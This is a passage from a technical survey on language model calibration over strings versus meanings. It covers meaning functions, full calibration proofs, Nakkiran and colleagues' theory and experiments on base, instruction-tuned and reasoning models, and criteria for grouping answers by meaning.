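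Even with matched pairs, good calibration under one meaning function does not guarantee good calibration under another. Suppose that on every question in a set, a model gives string *a*<sub>1</sub> a probability of 0.4, string *a*<sub>2</sub> 0.3 and string *b* 0.3. Strings *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> both mean *A*, and *b* means something else. The top string is *a*<sub>1</sub>, with a confidence of 0.4, and the top meaning is *A*, with a confidence of 0.7. Here are two possible sets of reference answers.

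| | *a*<sub>1</sub> | *a*<sub>2</sub> | *b* | Top string: confidence and fraction correct | Top meaning: confidence and fraction correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | | |
| References, case 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.7 and 0.4 |
| References, case 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.7 |

In case 1, the model is calibrated over strings but overconfident by 0.3 over meanings. In case 2, it is calibrated over meanings but overconfident by 0.3 over strings. A model can therefore be confidence-calibrated under a one-to-one function but not under a many-to-one function, or the reverse.

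This happens because confidence calibration checks only the top probability for each question. In case 1, the model gives *a*<sub>2</sub> too much probability and *b* too little, but neither is the top string, so the check over strings misses both errors. In case 2, the model gives *a*<sub>1</sub> too much and *a*<sub>2</sub> too little, and the errors cancel when the two strings are merged.

### Full calibration passes to coarser functions

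A stricter kind of calibration checks every probability. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) motivates it with two image classifiers for a self-driving car. Both give "no creature" a probability of 0.9, but one gives the remaining 0.1 to "person" and the other to "animal". Confidence calibration treats the two outputs alike, although the car might need to respond differently.

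Let π be the whole list of probabilities that the model gives to the meanings. The model is fully calibrated relative to *f* if, whenever π equals some list *v*, each meaning *k* turns out to be the meaning of the reference in a fraction *v<sub>k</sub>* of cases:

$$P\bigl(f(x,r) = k \mid \pi = v\bigr) = v_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

The model in the last example fails this test over strings in both cases. A model that passes the test for one meaning function also passes it for any coarser function, which is one that merges some of the first function's classes without splitting any.

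The proof considers all the questions on which the model gives the list *v*, and a merged class *A*. Each reference can fall in only one of the original classes that make up *A*, so the fraction of references in *A* is the sum of the fractions for those classes. By full calibration, this fraction equals the sum of those classes' probabilities in *v*, which is the probability that the coarser function gives to *A*.

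The second step is needed because different lists can become identical after merging. For example, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) both become (0.7, 0.3) when the first two classes merge. By the first step, *A* is correct 70% of the time among the questions with the first list and 70% of the time among those with the second. It is therefore correct 70% of the time among all of them together. In general, if ρ is the merged list and *w* is one of its values,

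$$P\bigl(r \text{ falls in } A \mid \rho = w\bigr) = E\Bigl[\,\sum_{k \in A} \pi_k \;\Big|\; \rho = w\Bigr] = w_A$$

where *E* denotes an average over questions. Averaging once more, over all the lists with the same highest probability, shows that the coarser function's confidence is calibrated too.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) restates: a fully calibrated classifier is also calibrated in every partial aspect. Wang and Holmes (2024) reach a similar conclusion for generated text in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*. Their calibration condition uses a map from texts to what matters for the task. The condition is the same as the one for strings if the map is one-to-one, and weaker if the map merges texts, for instance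 by keeping only their meaning.

Calibration over meanings does not imply calibration over strings. In case 2 above, the model is fully calibrated over the two meanings but not over the three strings. Checking several groupings can still miss such errors. Vaicenavicius and colleagues construct a three-class classifier that predicts six different lists of probabilities equally often. Merging any two classes gives calibrated probabilities, yet the original lists are wrong. For example, when the classifier predicts (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the true frequencies are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), and when it predicts (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), they are (0, 0.7, 0.3). The first class has a predicted probability of 0.1 in both lists, and its true frequency averages 0.1 across them, so any check that looks at one class at a time misses the errors.

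### When the merging depends on the question

The proof requires that whenever two questions have the same list of probabilities, the same classes merge on both. Meaning functions can violate this because the meaning of a string depends on the question. For example, the model that gives dates could instead be asked questions that make the convention clear, half from British documents, where "03/04" means 3 April, and half from American ones, where it means 4 March. The model gives the same probabilities on every question, regardless of the convention.

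| | "03/04" | "3 April" | "4 March" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, all questions | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| References, British questions | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| References, American questions | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| References, all questions | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The first and last rows are identical, so the model is fully calibrated over strings. On the British questions, its top meaning is 3 April, with a probability of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, but only half of the references have that meaning. On the American questions, its top meaning is 4 March, which also has a probability of 0.7 and is correct half of the time. The meaning confidence is 0.2 too high on both kinds of question.

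The guarantee holds again if the model is fully calibrated on the British and American questions separately. Nakkiran and colleagues discuss this stronger requirement, called multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated on several sets of questions at once.

Full calibration is also hard to check. According to *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024), the number of examples needed to test it grows exponentially with the number of classes. Even if a researcher rounds every probability to the nearest tenth, ten classes allow 92,378 possible lists of probabilities, and each list needs enough questions to estimate how often each class is correct. Confidence calibration with the same rounding needs at most ten groups. A language model can generate far more than ten strings, so full calibration over strings is even harder to check. Nakkiran and colleagues regard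 full calibration as too strong to expect in general, even over meanings. A researcher who wants calibrated confidence in meanings has to measure the calibration directly, with the meaning function that the application will use.

### Why calibration cannot select the function

Choosing the meaning function with the lowest calibration error could lead to a useless one. For example, a constant function assigns every string the same meaning, so "Paris" and "Rome" count as the same answer. The model expresses that meaning with a probability of 1, and every reference answer has it too. Confidence and accuracy are therefore both 100%, and the calibration error is exactly zero for any model on any set of questions.

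Less extreme functions raise the same problem. Suppose someone asks when the Bastille fell, and the meaning function can distinguish answers by day, month or year. A model might be 0.30 confident in the day, 0.60 in the month and 0.95 in the year, and all three could be calibrated over a large set of such questions. The confidence rises because the answers need less detail, and we can judge how much detail is enough only from the purpose of the question.

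Other measures do not prevent this. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Spiess and colleagues recommend it because, unlike ECE, it penalises giving every answer the overall accuracy as its confidence. GPT-3.5 solved about 72% of the problems in one programming benchmark, so using 72% as the confidence for every answer would give it a Brier score of 0.72 × 0.28, or about 0.20. A system that could distinguish good solutions from bad ones would get a lower score.

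A constant meaning function, however, gets a perfect Brier score of 0. The trick with 72% changes the confidence but not the test of correctness, so a better score can expose it. A constant function also changes the test, so every answer counts as correct. AUROC does not help either, because it compares correct answers with wrong ones and there are no wrong ones. These scores can rank different confidences for the same event, but a new meaning function defines a new event. The function therefore has to be chosen before calibration is measured, based on what the user needs to know.

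### The case for a one-to-one function

Some tasks require exact wording. If someone asks for the first line of a poem, a paraphrase is wrong. A computer command may fail because of one misplaced character, and a contract may require a prescribed phrase. Merging paraphrases in these cases would count failures as successes, and the resulting confidence would be too high for the user's purpose even if it were calibrated on a test that accepts paraphrases.

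In some tasks, such as choosing a letter from a list of options, each answer has essentially one string, so one-to-one and many-to-one functions give nearly the same result. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore treat multiple choice as a special case of their theory.

One-to-one functions also make a meaning's probability easier to calculate, because it is the probability of a single string, which anyone with access to the token probabilities can compute exactly. A many-to-one function requires adding up the probabilities of every wording of the meaning, and no one can list them all.

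Exact matching also gives the same verdict every time, but *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) warns that the verdict of a language model acting as judge may change when the researcher reruns it, changes the prompt, or uses a model from another family. Word-overlap scores are repeatable, but the same paper finds that two common families, BLEU and ROUGE, disagree substantially with each other and with language-model judges.

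Such errors can distort a calibration study. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings, but the judge misjudges 10% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones. Among answers with 80% confidence, the judge would mark 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 74% as correct. Among those with 95% confidence, it would mark 86% as correct. The model would look overconfident by 6 and 9 percentage points, respectively.

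Errors in the verdicts can also change which method of measuring confidence appears best. *MCQA-Eval* (2025) added increasing amounts of noise to the verdicts and found that the methods' ranking became unstable. It proposes comparing the methods on multiple-choice questions instead, because the dataset already specifies the correct option. This is a strong argument for controlled comparisons, but it does not show that a method that does well on multiple choice will also do well when the model writes its own answer.

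### The case for a many-to-one function

For most open-ended questions, the exact wording of the reference answer is arbitrary. Its author could have written "Paris" or "It's Paris", and a user would accept either. Exact matching is repeatable, but it always rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference.

Wang and Holmes show that a model whose answers are always longer than the references will fail the test of calibration over strings, however good the answers are. They note that training on instructions may lead models to answer this way. Suppose the references are all single words and a model answers "The capital of France is Paris" with a probability of 0.9. The answer is correct, but exact matching gives it an accuracy of zero, so the model's measured overconfidence is 0.9.

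The same problem affects code. Spiess and colleagues call exact matching "overly strict" because a program can differ from the reference solution and still pass every test. They prefer to run the tests, which accept any program that behaves as required. This amounts to a many-to-one judgment without a language model as judge. However, tests may be incomplete or incorrect, and some pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code.

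A model can also be calibrated below the level of meaning and still produce worthless text. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) give the example of trigram models, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. If "of" follows "the capital" 60% of the time in the training text, a trigram model gives it a probability of 0.6. Its word probabilities are therefore naturally calibrated, but it mostly generates gibberish. For this reason, Kalai and Vempala define calibration over pieces of information, using a function that extracts one claim from each document. Their argument is directly about tokens, but it applies to whole strings to the extent that any fact can be stated in many ways.

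Even a calibrated string confidence may not be the probability a user needs. In the four-way example, 0.40 is an accurate probability that the reference has the same wording as the model's top string, but a user deciding whether to trust the answer needs the probability that it is right, 0.80. Under the exam rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, with a threshold of 75%, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and "I don't know" scores 0. A model guided by the string confidence would say "I don't know", although answering would score 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 points on average. If the model had more ways to word the same answer, as with surface form competition, the string confidence would fall further, but the chance of being right would not change.

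The main drawback of a many-to-one function is that it makes calibration harder to measure. Kalai and Vempala concede that calibration over meanings may be intractable to measure because a fact can be expressed in so many ways, and suggest that experiments may be easier in artificial settings where each fact has one standard description. In ordinary settings, researchers must rely on samples and an imperfect judge. A many-to-one function is usually still the better choice for an open-ended question, because an approximate measure of whether the model is right is more useful than an exact measure of whether it will use the reference's words, provided that the researcher checks the judge's errors.

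Merging wordings that share a meaning does not make the resulting confidence accurate. In Dixon's medical example, the wordings that mean "urgent" have a total probability of 0.60. A separate correction, fitted to cases where the right probabilities are known, might turn this into a probability of 0.51 that the patient's condition is urgent. Nakkiran and colleagues also accept that a model may be calibrated under some meaning functions and not others, and they try to predict which with their theory.

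## When are language models calibrated over meanings?

Nakkiran and colleagues predict that a base model will be calibrated over meanings if, before generating its first token, it can predict how likely it is to express each meaning. In their experiments, base models that answered directly were well calibrated on four sets of questions. Many models were not well calibrated after further training or when they reasoned step by step. Studies of newer models from 2026 have had mixed results.

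### How overconfidence raises the training penalty

Suppose a base model has a meaning confidence of 70% on some group of questions, but its top meaning is right only 60% of the time. We can scale down the probability of every string in the top meaning class by the same factor, so that the class's total falls from 70% to 60%, and scale up the probabilities of all the other strings so that their total rises from 30% to 40%.

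On 60% of the questions, the reference answer is in the top class. Its probability is multiplied by 0.60/0.70, so the training penalty, the negative logarithm of this probability, rises by 0.154 nats. On the other 40%, its probability is multiplied by 0.40/0.30, so the penalty falls by 0.288 nats. The average change is 0.60 × 0.154 − 0.40 × 0.288, or about −0.023 nats per question, so lowering the confidence reduces the average penalty.

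The wording of the reference does not affect this calculation, because the probability of every string in a class changes by the same factor. This is how a penalty on exact tokens can affect calibration over meanings. Kalai and colleagues' argument about base models has the same form but groups strings by probability instead of meaning.

### Calibration as the absence of such improvements

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no improvement of this kind is left. Let τ be any rule that assigns each level of confidence a number between −1 and 1. The rule changes the model's probabilities as follows:

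$$P_\tau(s \mid x) = \frac{P(s \mid x)}{Z} \times \begin{cases} e^{\tau(C)} & \text{if } f(x,s) = m_{\text{top}} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

As before, *C* is the meaning confidence and *m*<sub>top</sub> is the most probable meaning. *Z* rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. In the example, τ(0.7) is about −0.44. The theorem states that a model is confidence-calibrated relative to *f* if and only if, for every τ,

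$$E\bigl[-\log P(r \mid x)\bigr] \le E\bigl[-\log P_\tau(r \mid x)\bigr]$$

where *r* is the reference answer and *E* is the average over questions.

To see why, replace τ with ετ and start from ε = 0, where nothing has changed yet. Let *Y* be 1 if the reference has the top meaning and 0 otherwise. The slope of the average penalty at ε = 0 is

$$E\bigl[\tau(C)\,(C - Y)\bigr]$$

If the model is calibrated, the average of *Y* equals *C* at every level of confidence, so the slope is zero for every τ. The penalty is a convex function of ε, so a point with zero slope is its minimum, and no τ can lower it. If the model is miscalibrated, a τ that is negative where the model is overconfident and positive where it is underconfident makes the slope negative, so a small step lowers the penalty.

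The theorem holds for any meaning function, sensible or not. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version, which implies that if the average calibration error is *c*, the loss can be reduced by at least 2*c*² nats per question. For an error of 0.1, that is 0.02 nats, close to the 0.023 in the example. For an error of 0.02, the possible reduction can be as small as 0.0008 nats. Training therefore puts much more pressure on large errors than on small ones.

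### Why the model must foresee its answer

The change above applies to complete strings, but a language model chooses one token at a time. To make answers that mean Paris less probable, it has to start adjusting probabilities at the first token, before the answer exists. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the new probability of a token *t* must be proportional to

$$P(t \mid x, \text{earlier tokens}) \times \bigl[1 + (e^{\tau(C)} - 1)\,g(t)\bigr]$$

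where *g*(*t*) is the probability that the finished answer will have the top meaning if *t* comes next. Here is an invented example in which the model has to lower its confidence in Paris from 0.70 to 0.60.

| First token | Old probability | Chance that the answer will mean Paris | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.50 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| "It" | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
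| "Rome" | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.13 |

The multiplied probabilities add up to 0.75, so dividing each by 0.75 gives the last column. "It" becomes slightly more probable, although half of the answers that begin with "It" mean Paris. The same formula lowers the probability of Paris after "It" from 0.50 to 0.39, so the total probability of Paris is 0.43 + 0.44 × 0.39, or 0.60.

To make the change, the model needs *C* before the first token and *g*(*t*) at every later step. Both describe the model's own future output, so predicting them doesn't require the right answer. A model could accurately predict that 70% of its answers will be Paris without any information about whether Paris is correct.

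### Which steps are proved

The full argument has three steps, with different amounts of support.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| If a model can foresee its meanings, it can easily learn the changes described above. | A proof that a small circuit added to the model could carry them out, but no proof that training would find that circuit |
| Base training removes every improvement that is easy to learn. | An assumption, with a proof of a related result |
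| A model with no improvement of this kind left is calibrated over meanings. | A full proof |

The related result in the second row, by Błasiok and colleagues, is about networks that have the lowest possible penalty for their size. If a small network can represent a set of changes, then those changes would not lower the penalty of a slightly larger network of this kind. Real training does not reach the lowest possible penalty, so the proof does not establish the assumption for networks trained in practice. The assumption is still much weaker than assuming that the model is as good as it could be.

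The assumption may also explain why the image classifiers tested by Guo and colleagues were overconfident when base language models usually are not. Classifier developers care about the error rate and often keep training after the penalty on new images has begun to rise, whereas language model developers monitor the penalty on new text and stop before it rises.

Nakkiran and colleagues draw three predictions from the argument. Base models should be calibrated over meanings when they answer directly. Models trained with a different objective, such as satisfying human preferences, may or may not be calibrated. Models that reason before answering also need not be calibrated, because they often cannot predict which answer the reasoning will lead to.

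### How the researchers tested the predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Most of the models were from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from four datasets: GSM8K (school word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen because earlier OpenAI models found them hard).

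Each prompt contained five worked examples in one of three styles: a word or short phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer. For every question, the researchers drew 50 answers at temperature 1 and used the share with the most common meaning as the meaning confidence.

A simple program extracted and compared the final answers when the model answered a mathematics problem briefly or after reasoning. In the other cases, the language model Qwen3-14B helped extract short answers or judge which ones matched. The researchers measured miscalibration with a smoothed version of ECE that has no sharp boundaries between bins. With their settings, it is comparable to ordinary ECE with bins 0.05 wide.

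### Base models that answer directly

Nearly all base models were well calibrated whether they answered briefly or in a full sentence, even though a full sentence allows many more wordings of the same answer. This fits the theory, which requires the model to predict the meaning of its answer but not the wording.

The smoothed errors for two sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2 show how large the differences can be.

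| Style | 8B, base | 8B, further trained | 14B, base | 14B, further trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0.017 | 0.947 | 0.030 | 0.951 |
| Sentence | 0.031 | 0.507 | 0.024 | 0.504 |
| Step by step | 0.203 | 0.126 | 0.202 | 0.154 |

An overconfident model's calibration error cannot exceed the fraction of questions it gets wrong. An error of 0.95 therefore means that the further-trained models put almost all their probability on brief answers that were wrong at least 95% of the time. Competition problems are very hard to solve without intermediate steps, but a base model can stay calibrated on them by spreading its probability over many guesses.

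The brief answers of the further-trained models may be a special case. Some models, especially Qwen models, reasoned even when the prompt asked for a single word. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore discarded responses longer than about 15 characters when they asked for brief mathematical answers, and their figures cover only the responses that remained. For full sentences, the further-trained models' errors of about 0.5 are still far above those of the base models.

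### The effect of further training

The most direct test of the effect of further training compares the base model Mistral-7B with two versions trained further. Other developers trained the first version on examples of instructions and good responses, with the same logarithmic penalty as in base training. The second also went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in a pair more probable relative to the other. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two models were better calibrated.

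The theory predicts this, because the logarithmic penalty is lowest on average when probabilities match frequencies, and DPO's objective does not have this property. The comparison covers only one family of models, but unlike most comparisons of base and chat models, it separates the stages of training.

Nakkiran and colleagues blamed the loss of calibration on "RL instruction-tuning" in their preprint, but changed this to "instruction-tuning procedures" in the version published at ICLR 2026. The new phrase covers DPO, which many researchers do not count as reinforcement learning. But it seems too broad, since the Mistral model with only supervised training on instructions stayed better calibrated.

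Rewarding correct answers can also cause overconfidence. Suppose that, on questions of a certain kind, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the model cannot distinguish the two cases. If it answers A with probability *q* and B otherwise, it is right in a fraction 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) of cases. This is 52% when *q* is 0.6 and 60% when *q* is 1. The reward therefore pushes the model's confidence in A towards 1, while the logarithmic penalty is lowest when *q* is 0.6.

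In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) likewise attribute poor calibration to right-or-wrong rewards, which penalise confident errors no more than hesitant ones. They propose a reward that takes the meaning of the answers into account.

Part of the gap between base and chat models may come from the format of the prompt. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, instruction tuning raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points on average across six pairs of models, while raising accuracy by 3.7%. Adding the markers that format a prompt as a chat raised ECE by another 2.7 points. Nakkiran and colleagues used such markers for the further-trained models but not for the base models, so their comparison includes both effects.

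### The effect of step-by-step reasoning

Base models were poorly calibrated on both sets of mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step, but they were calibrated on the same problems when they answered immediately. The cause was therefore not the subject but the reasoning, which left the models unable to predict their answers in advance. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that reasoning helps because it lets a model reach answers that it could not have produced immediately, and those are the answers it cannot predict.

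Base models that reasoned were underconfident, though the theory does not predict the direction of the error. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but often many of the 50 differed from it. If each attempt reaches the right number 60% of the time and the mistakes scatter over many different numbers, the right number will nearly always be the most common answer. Accuracy is then close to 100%, but the meaning confidence is only 60%.

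The model is underconfident only about the most common answer, since a single attempt is right 60% of the time.

Further-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct-2. Reasoning disrupts the calibration of base models, but it can improve the calibration of models that further training has made overconfident, presumably because more of their confident answers are then right. For example, the further-trained Qwen3 models had much smaller calibration errors when they reasoned (0.126 and 0.154) than when they answered in a sentence (0.507 and 0.504).

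### Testing whether models can foresee their answers

Nakkiran and colleagues also measured foresight directly. They took five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and sampled each model 50 times on every GSM8K question in each of the three styles. They then trained a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to each model, to give final answers immediately, with the same frequencies as the original model. For step-by-step reasoning, the adapter had to predict how often the original model would reach each answer, without doing the reasoning itself.

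On 2,000 questions held back from training, they compared the adapter's distribution *Q* with the original model's meaning distribution:

$$\text{gap} = E\bigl[-\log Q(M \mid x)\bigr] - H(M)$$

The first term is the adapter's average penalty when it predicts the original model's answers. *H*(*M*) is the semantic entropy averaged over the questions, which is the lowest average penalty any predictor could achieve. A gap of zero therefore means that the adapter predicts the model's answers as well as possible. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers, so it could in principle help detect poor calibration on questions that nobody has answered.

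Models with small gaps were well calibrated, and those with large gaps were not. The evidence is thin, though, because it covers only 15 combinations of model and style, from one model family and one dataset. The combinations with large gaps were those with step-by-step reasoning, plus the smallest model answering in sentences. Reasoning changes much more than foresight, so the poor calibration with reasoning could have other causes. The smallest model is stronger evidence, because it had both a large gap and a large calibration error without reasoning.

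### The effect of model size

Nakkiran and colleagues found no link between calibration and ability among base models that answered directly. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, because developers often do not disclose how much data and computation went into a model. Even models with at most a billion parameters were well calibrated. A weak model can be calibrated if its confidence is as low as its accuracy.

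Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions found that larger base models were better calibrated. This does not conflict with the findings of Nakkiran and colleagues, who measured the probability of a meaning in open-ended answers. Higher accuracy limits how overconfident a model can be. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly cannot be overconfident by more than 0.05 on average.

By contrast, base models are miscalibrated over the exact wording of long texts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared the entropy of a model's generated text with the model's average log loss on human text. The two should be equal if the model's uncertainty is accurate. In base models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, tested on texts of up to 1,024 tokens, the entropy per token was too high and kept rising as the text grew longer. This may be because a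 model that generates an odd token continues from it and drifts further from normal text.

On encyclopedia articles and stories, the error scaled roughly as model size to the power −0.05, so a model 100 times larger would have an error only about 21% smaller. For computer code, the exponent was about −0.3, so the same increase in size would reduce the error by about 75%. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy, and in the largest models the entropy became too low.

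A base model can thus be calibrated over the meanings of short answers and badly calibrated over long strings. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory allows for this because it covers only improvements that are easy to learn. Cao and colleagues prove that it is possible to correct the entropy without raising the penalty if some model can accurately predict the entropy of the remaining text. Predicting this entropy for a long story is probably much harder than predicting the answer to a trivia question.

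### Limits of the theory and the experiments

Strictly, the theory covers only questions from the same distribution as the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that base models behave as if they had trained on ordinary trivia and mathematics questions, because their training data are varied. They expect poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common human misconceptions, since a model that repeats misconceptions as often as they appear in its training data will often be wrong. The prompt also needs to resemble the training data, and its five worked examples probably help.

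Nakkiran and colleagues extend the theorem to multicalibration, which here means calibration on several datasets at once. The model then also has to identify which kind of question it is answering, which is easy for datasets as different as these.

The theory covers only confidence in the most probable meaning. An analogous theorem holds for full calibration, but full calibration corresponds to a far larger set of possible changes, because each change may depend on the whole list of probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect a model to learn all these changes.

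Finally, Qwen3-14B did some of the merging, so its mistakes could affect both the measured confidence and the verdicts. These mistakes cannot explain the main result, because base models were also calibrated when they answered mathematics problems briefly, and a simple program compared those answers.

### Newer instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Several studies from 2026 estimated a model's meaning confidence by measuring how often its sampled answers agree. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results. The study sampled ten long answers per prompt, 685,000 in total, from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models on science and mathematics questions. Agreement between the answers was well calibrated across model families, which Nakkiran and colleagues' theory does not predict.

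Two features of the study make this result weaker than it sounds. First, for multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues asked the model about each of the four options separately, so they measured its confidence in judging a single option correct or incorrect. A model that rejected every option would be right on three quarters of these judgments. Second, their summary measure is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. If answers with confidences of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 were right 20%, 40% and 60% of the time, the correlation would be perfect, but the model would be overconfident by 0.3 throughout. They do report that the reliability diagrams showed good alignment.

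When models had to choose A, B, C or D, instruction tuning pushed the probability of the answer letter close to 1 in most families, though not in Mistral's models. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral also gave the answer letter a probability close to 1, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 largely avoided this problem.

For a reasoning model, this letter probability differs from meaning confidence because it depends on the reasoning already written. Suppose seven of ten attempts conclude B, three conclude C, and the model gives the chosen letter a probability of 0.99 each time. The meaning confidence in B is about 0.70.

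In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family and found severe overconfidence. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course had collected the answers, with 50 samples per question at temperature 1. These are the results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Model and prompt | Average agreement | Most common answer correct | ECE |
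|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct | 0.80 | 52% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 0.89 | 48% | 0.41 |

When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the most common one was still wrong 48% of the time. On 28% of the questions, the model was confidently wrong for every participant who tested it, so chance in the sampling cannot be the main cause. Step-by-step reasoning made the smaller model more accurate but barely changed how much its answers agreed, so its calibration error fell. The further-trained Qwen3 models in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments also had smaller calibration errors when they reasoned.

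The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated part of the test with known versions on 48 questions and got the same ECE of 0.41 for GPT-4.1. A smaller, exploratory check found similar overconfidence in Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.7.

The difference in method may explain part of the disagreement with Müller and colleagues, who also used GPQA questions. Ding found that some of the agreement came from a preference for options in certain positions, and asking about each option separately should reduce this effect. Müller and colleagues also asked for reasoning in every prompt, while GPT-4.1 answered directly. Nobody has tested the same models with both methods.

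Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in Qwen3 models while keeping the weights, prompts and sampling settings the same. Althoubi drew eight answers per question and calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question are identical. If five answers are wrong and four of those are the same, this probability is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4), or 0.6.

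Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five datasets. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The increase remained when the comparison included only questions on which the model made errors both with and without reasoning. This held in all nine comparisons with enough such questions, so the increase was not just a result of the model failing on different questions when it reasoned.

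Base models were underconfident because their mistakes were scattered, but a reasoning model's wrong attempts are more likely to agree, which makes its meaning confidence too high. Reasoning models are also wrong less often. With reasoning on, the share of questions on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Althoubi sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and discarded improbable tokens, so the frequencies differ from the models' own probabilities, but this applied equally with reasoning on and off.

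Both modes come after further training, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of that training from those of reasoning. Separating them would also require the base version, as in the Mistral comparison, but outside researchers cannot access the base versions of commercial models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude.

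## When do two answers count as having the same meaning, and how are they sorted?

In many of the experiments above, a program decided which answers shared a meaning. Such a program needs a rule for when two answers mean the same thing and a procedure for applying that rule to a batch of answers. Both affect the meaning confidence.

*A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) points out that a criterion divides answers into separate classes only if it is an equivalence relation. Every answer must match itself, B must match A if A matches B, and A must match C if A matches B and B matches C. The last property, transitivity, often fails in practice. Requiring identical spelling satisfies all three, but it counts every paraphrase as a new meaning.

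### Sense and reference

In 1892 the philosopher Gottlob Frege distinguished an expression's reference, the thing it picks out, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but have different senses. Anyone who understands two expressions with the same sense can tell that they refer to the same thing, whereas finding this out about expressions with different senses adds to what a person knows.

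*From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) used this distinction to test GPT-3.5. The model answered a question, paraphrased or translated the question, and then answered the new version. Because the model wrote the new version, the test relied on the model's own standard for what counts as the same meaning rather than the researchers'. GPT-3.5 often gave inconsistent answers, even about simple facts.

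To score such a test, researchers have to decide when two answers agree. In one illustration, the model answers "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German. Ohmer and colleagues count these answers as consistent because they refer to the same city, even though the right answer is Rabat.

Readers usually care about what an answer refers to, but having the same reference is too loose a criterion for having the same meaning. "The city that has the Space Needle" refers to Seattle, yet it is useless as an answer to "Where is the Space Needle?" Frege also took the reference of a whole sentence to be its truth value, so sorting full-sentence answers by reference would put all true answers in one class and all false answers in another.

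### Six answers under different criteria

Suppose a model gives these six answers to "Where is the Space Needle?", with invented probabilities.

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Seattle" | 0.30 |
| "Seattle, WA" | 0.15 |
| "The Space Needle is in Seattle" | 0.10 |
| "The largest city in Washington" | 0.10 |
| "A city in Washington" | 0.15 |
| "Tacoma" | 0.20 |

Research on generated answers most often counts two answers as having the same meaning if each entails the other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced this use of mutual entailment.

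Kuhn and colleagues apply the test to each answer together with the question. The word "Seattle" alone entails nothing because it is not a statement, but read after the question, it means that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

| Criterion | Largest class | Meaning confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same string | "Seattle" | 0.30 |
| Mutual entailment, ignoring the question | "Seattle" | 0.30 |
| Same sense | "Seattle" and "The Space Needle is in Seattle" | 0.40 |
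| Mutual entailment, given the question | The same two and "Seattle, WA" | 0.55 |
| Same extracted short answer | The same three | 0.55 |
| Same reference | The same three and "The largest city in Washington" | 0.65 |
| Same state | All six | 1.00 |

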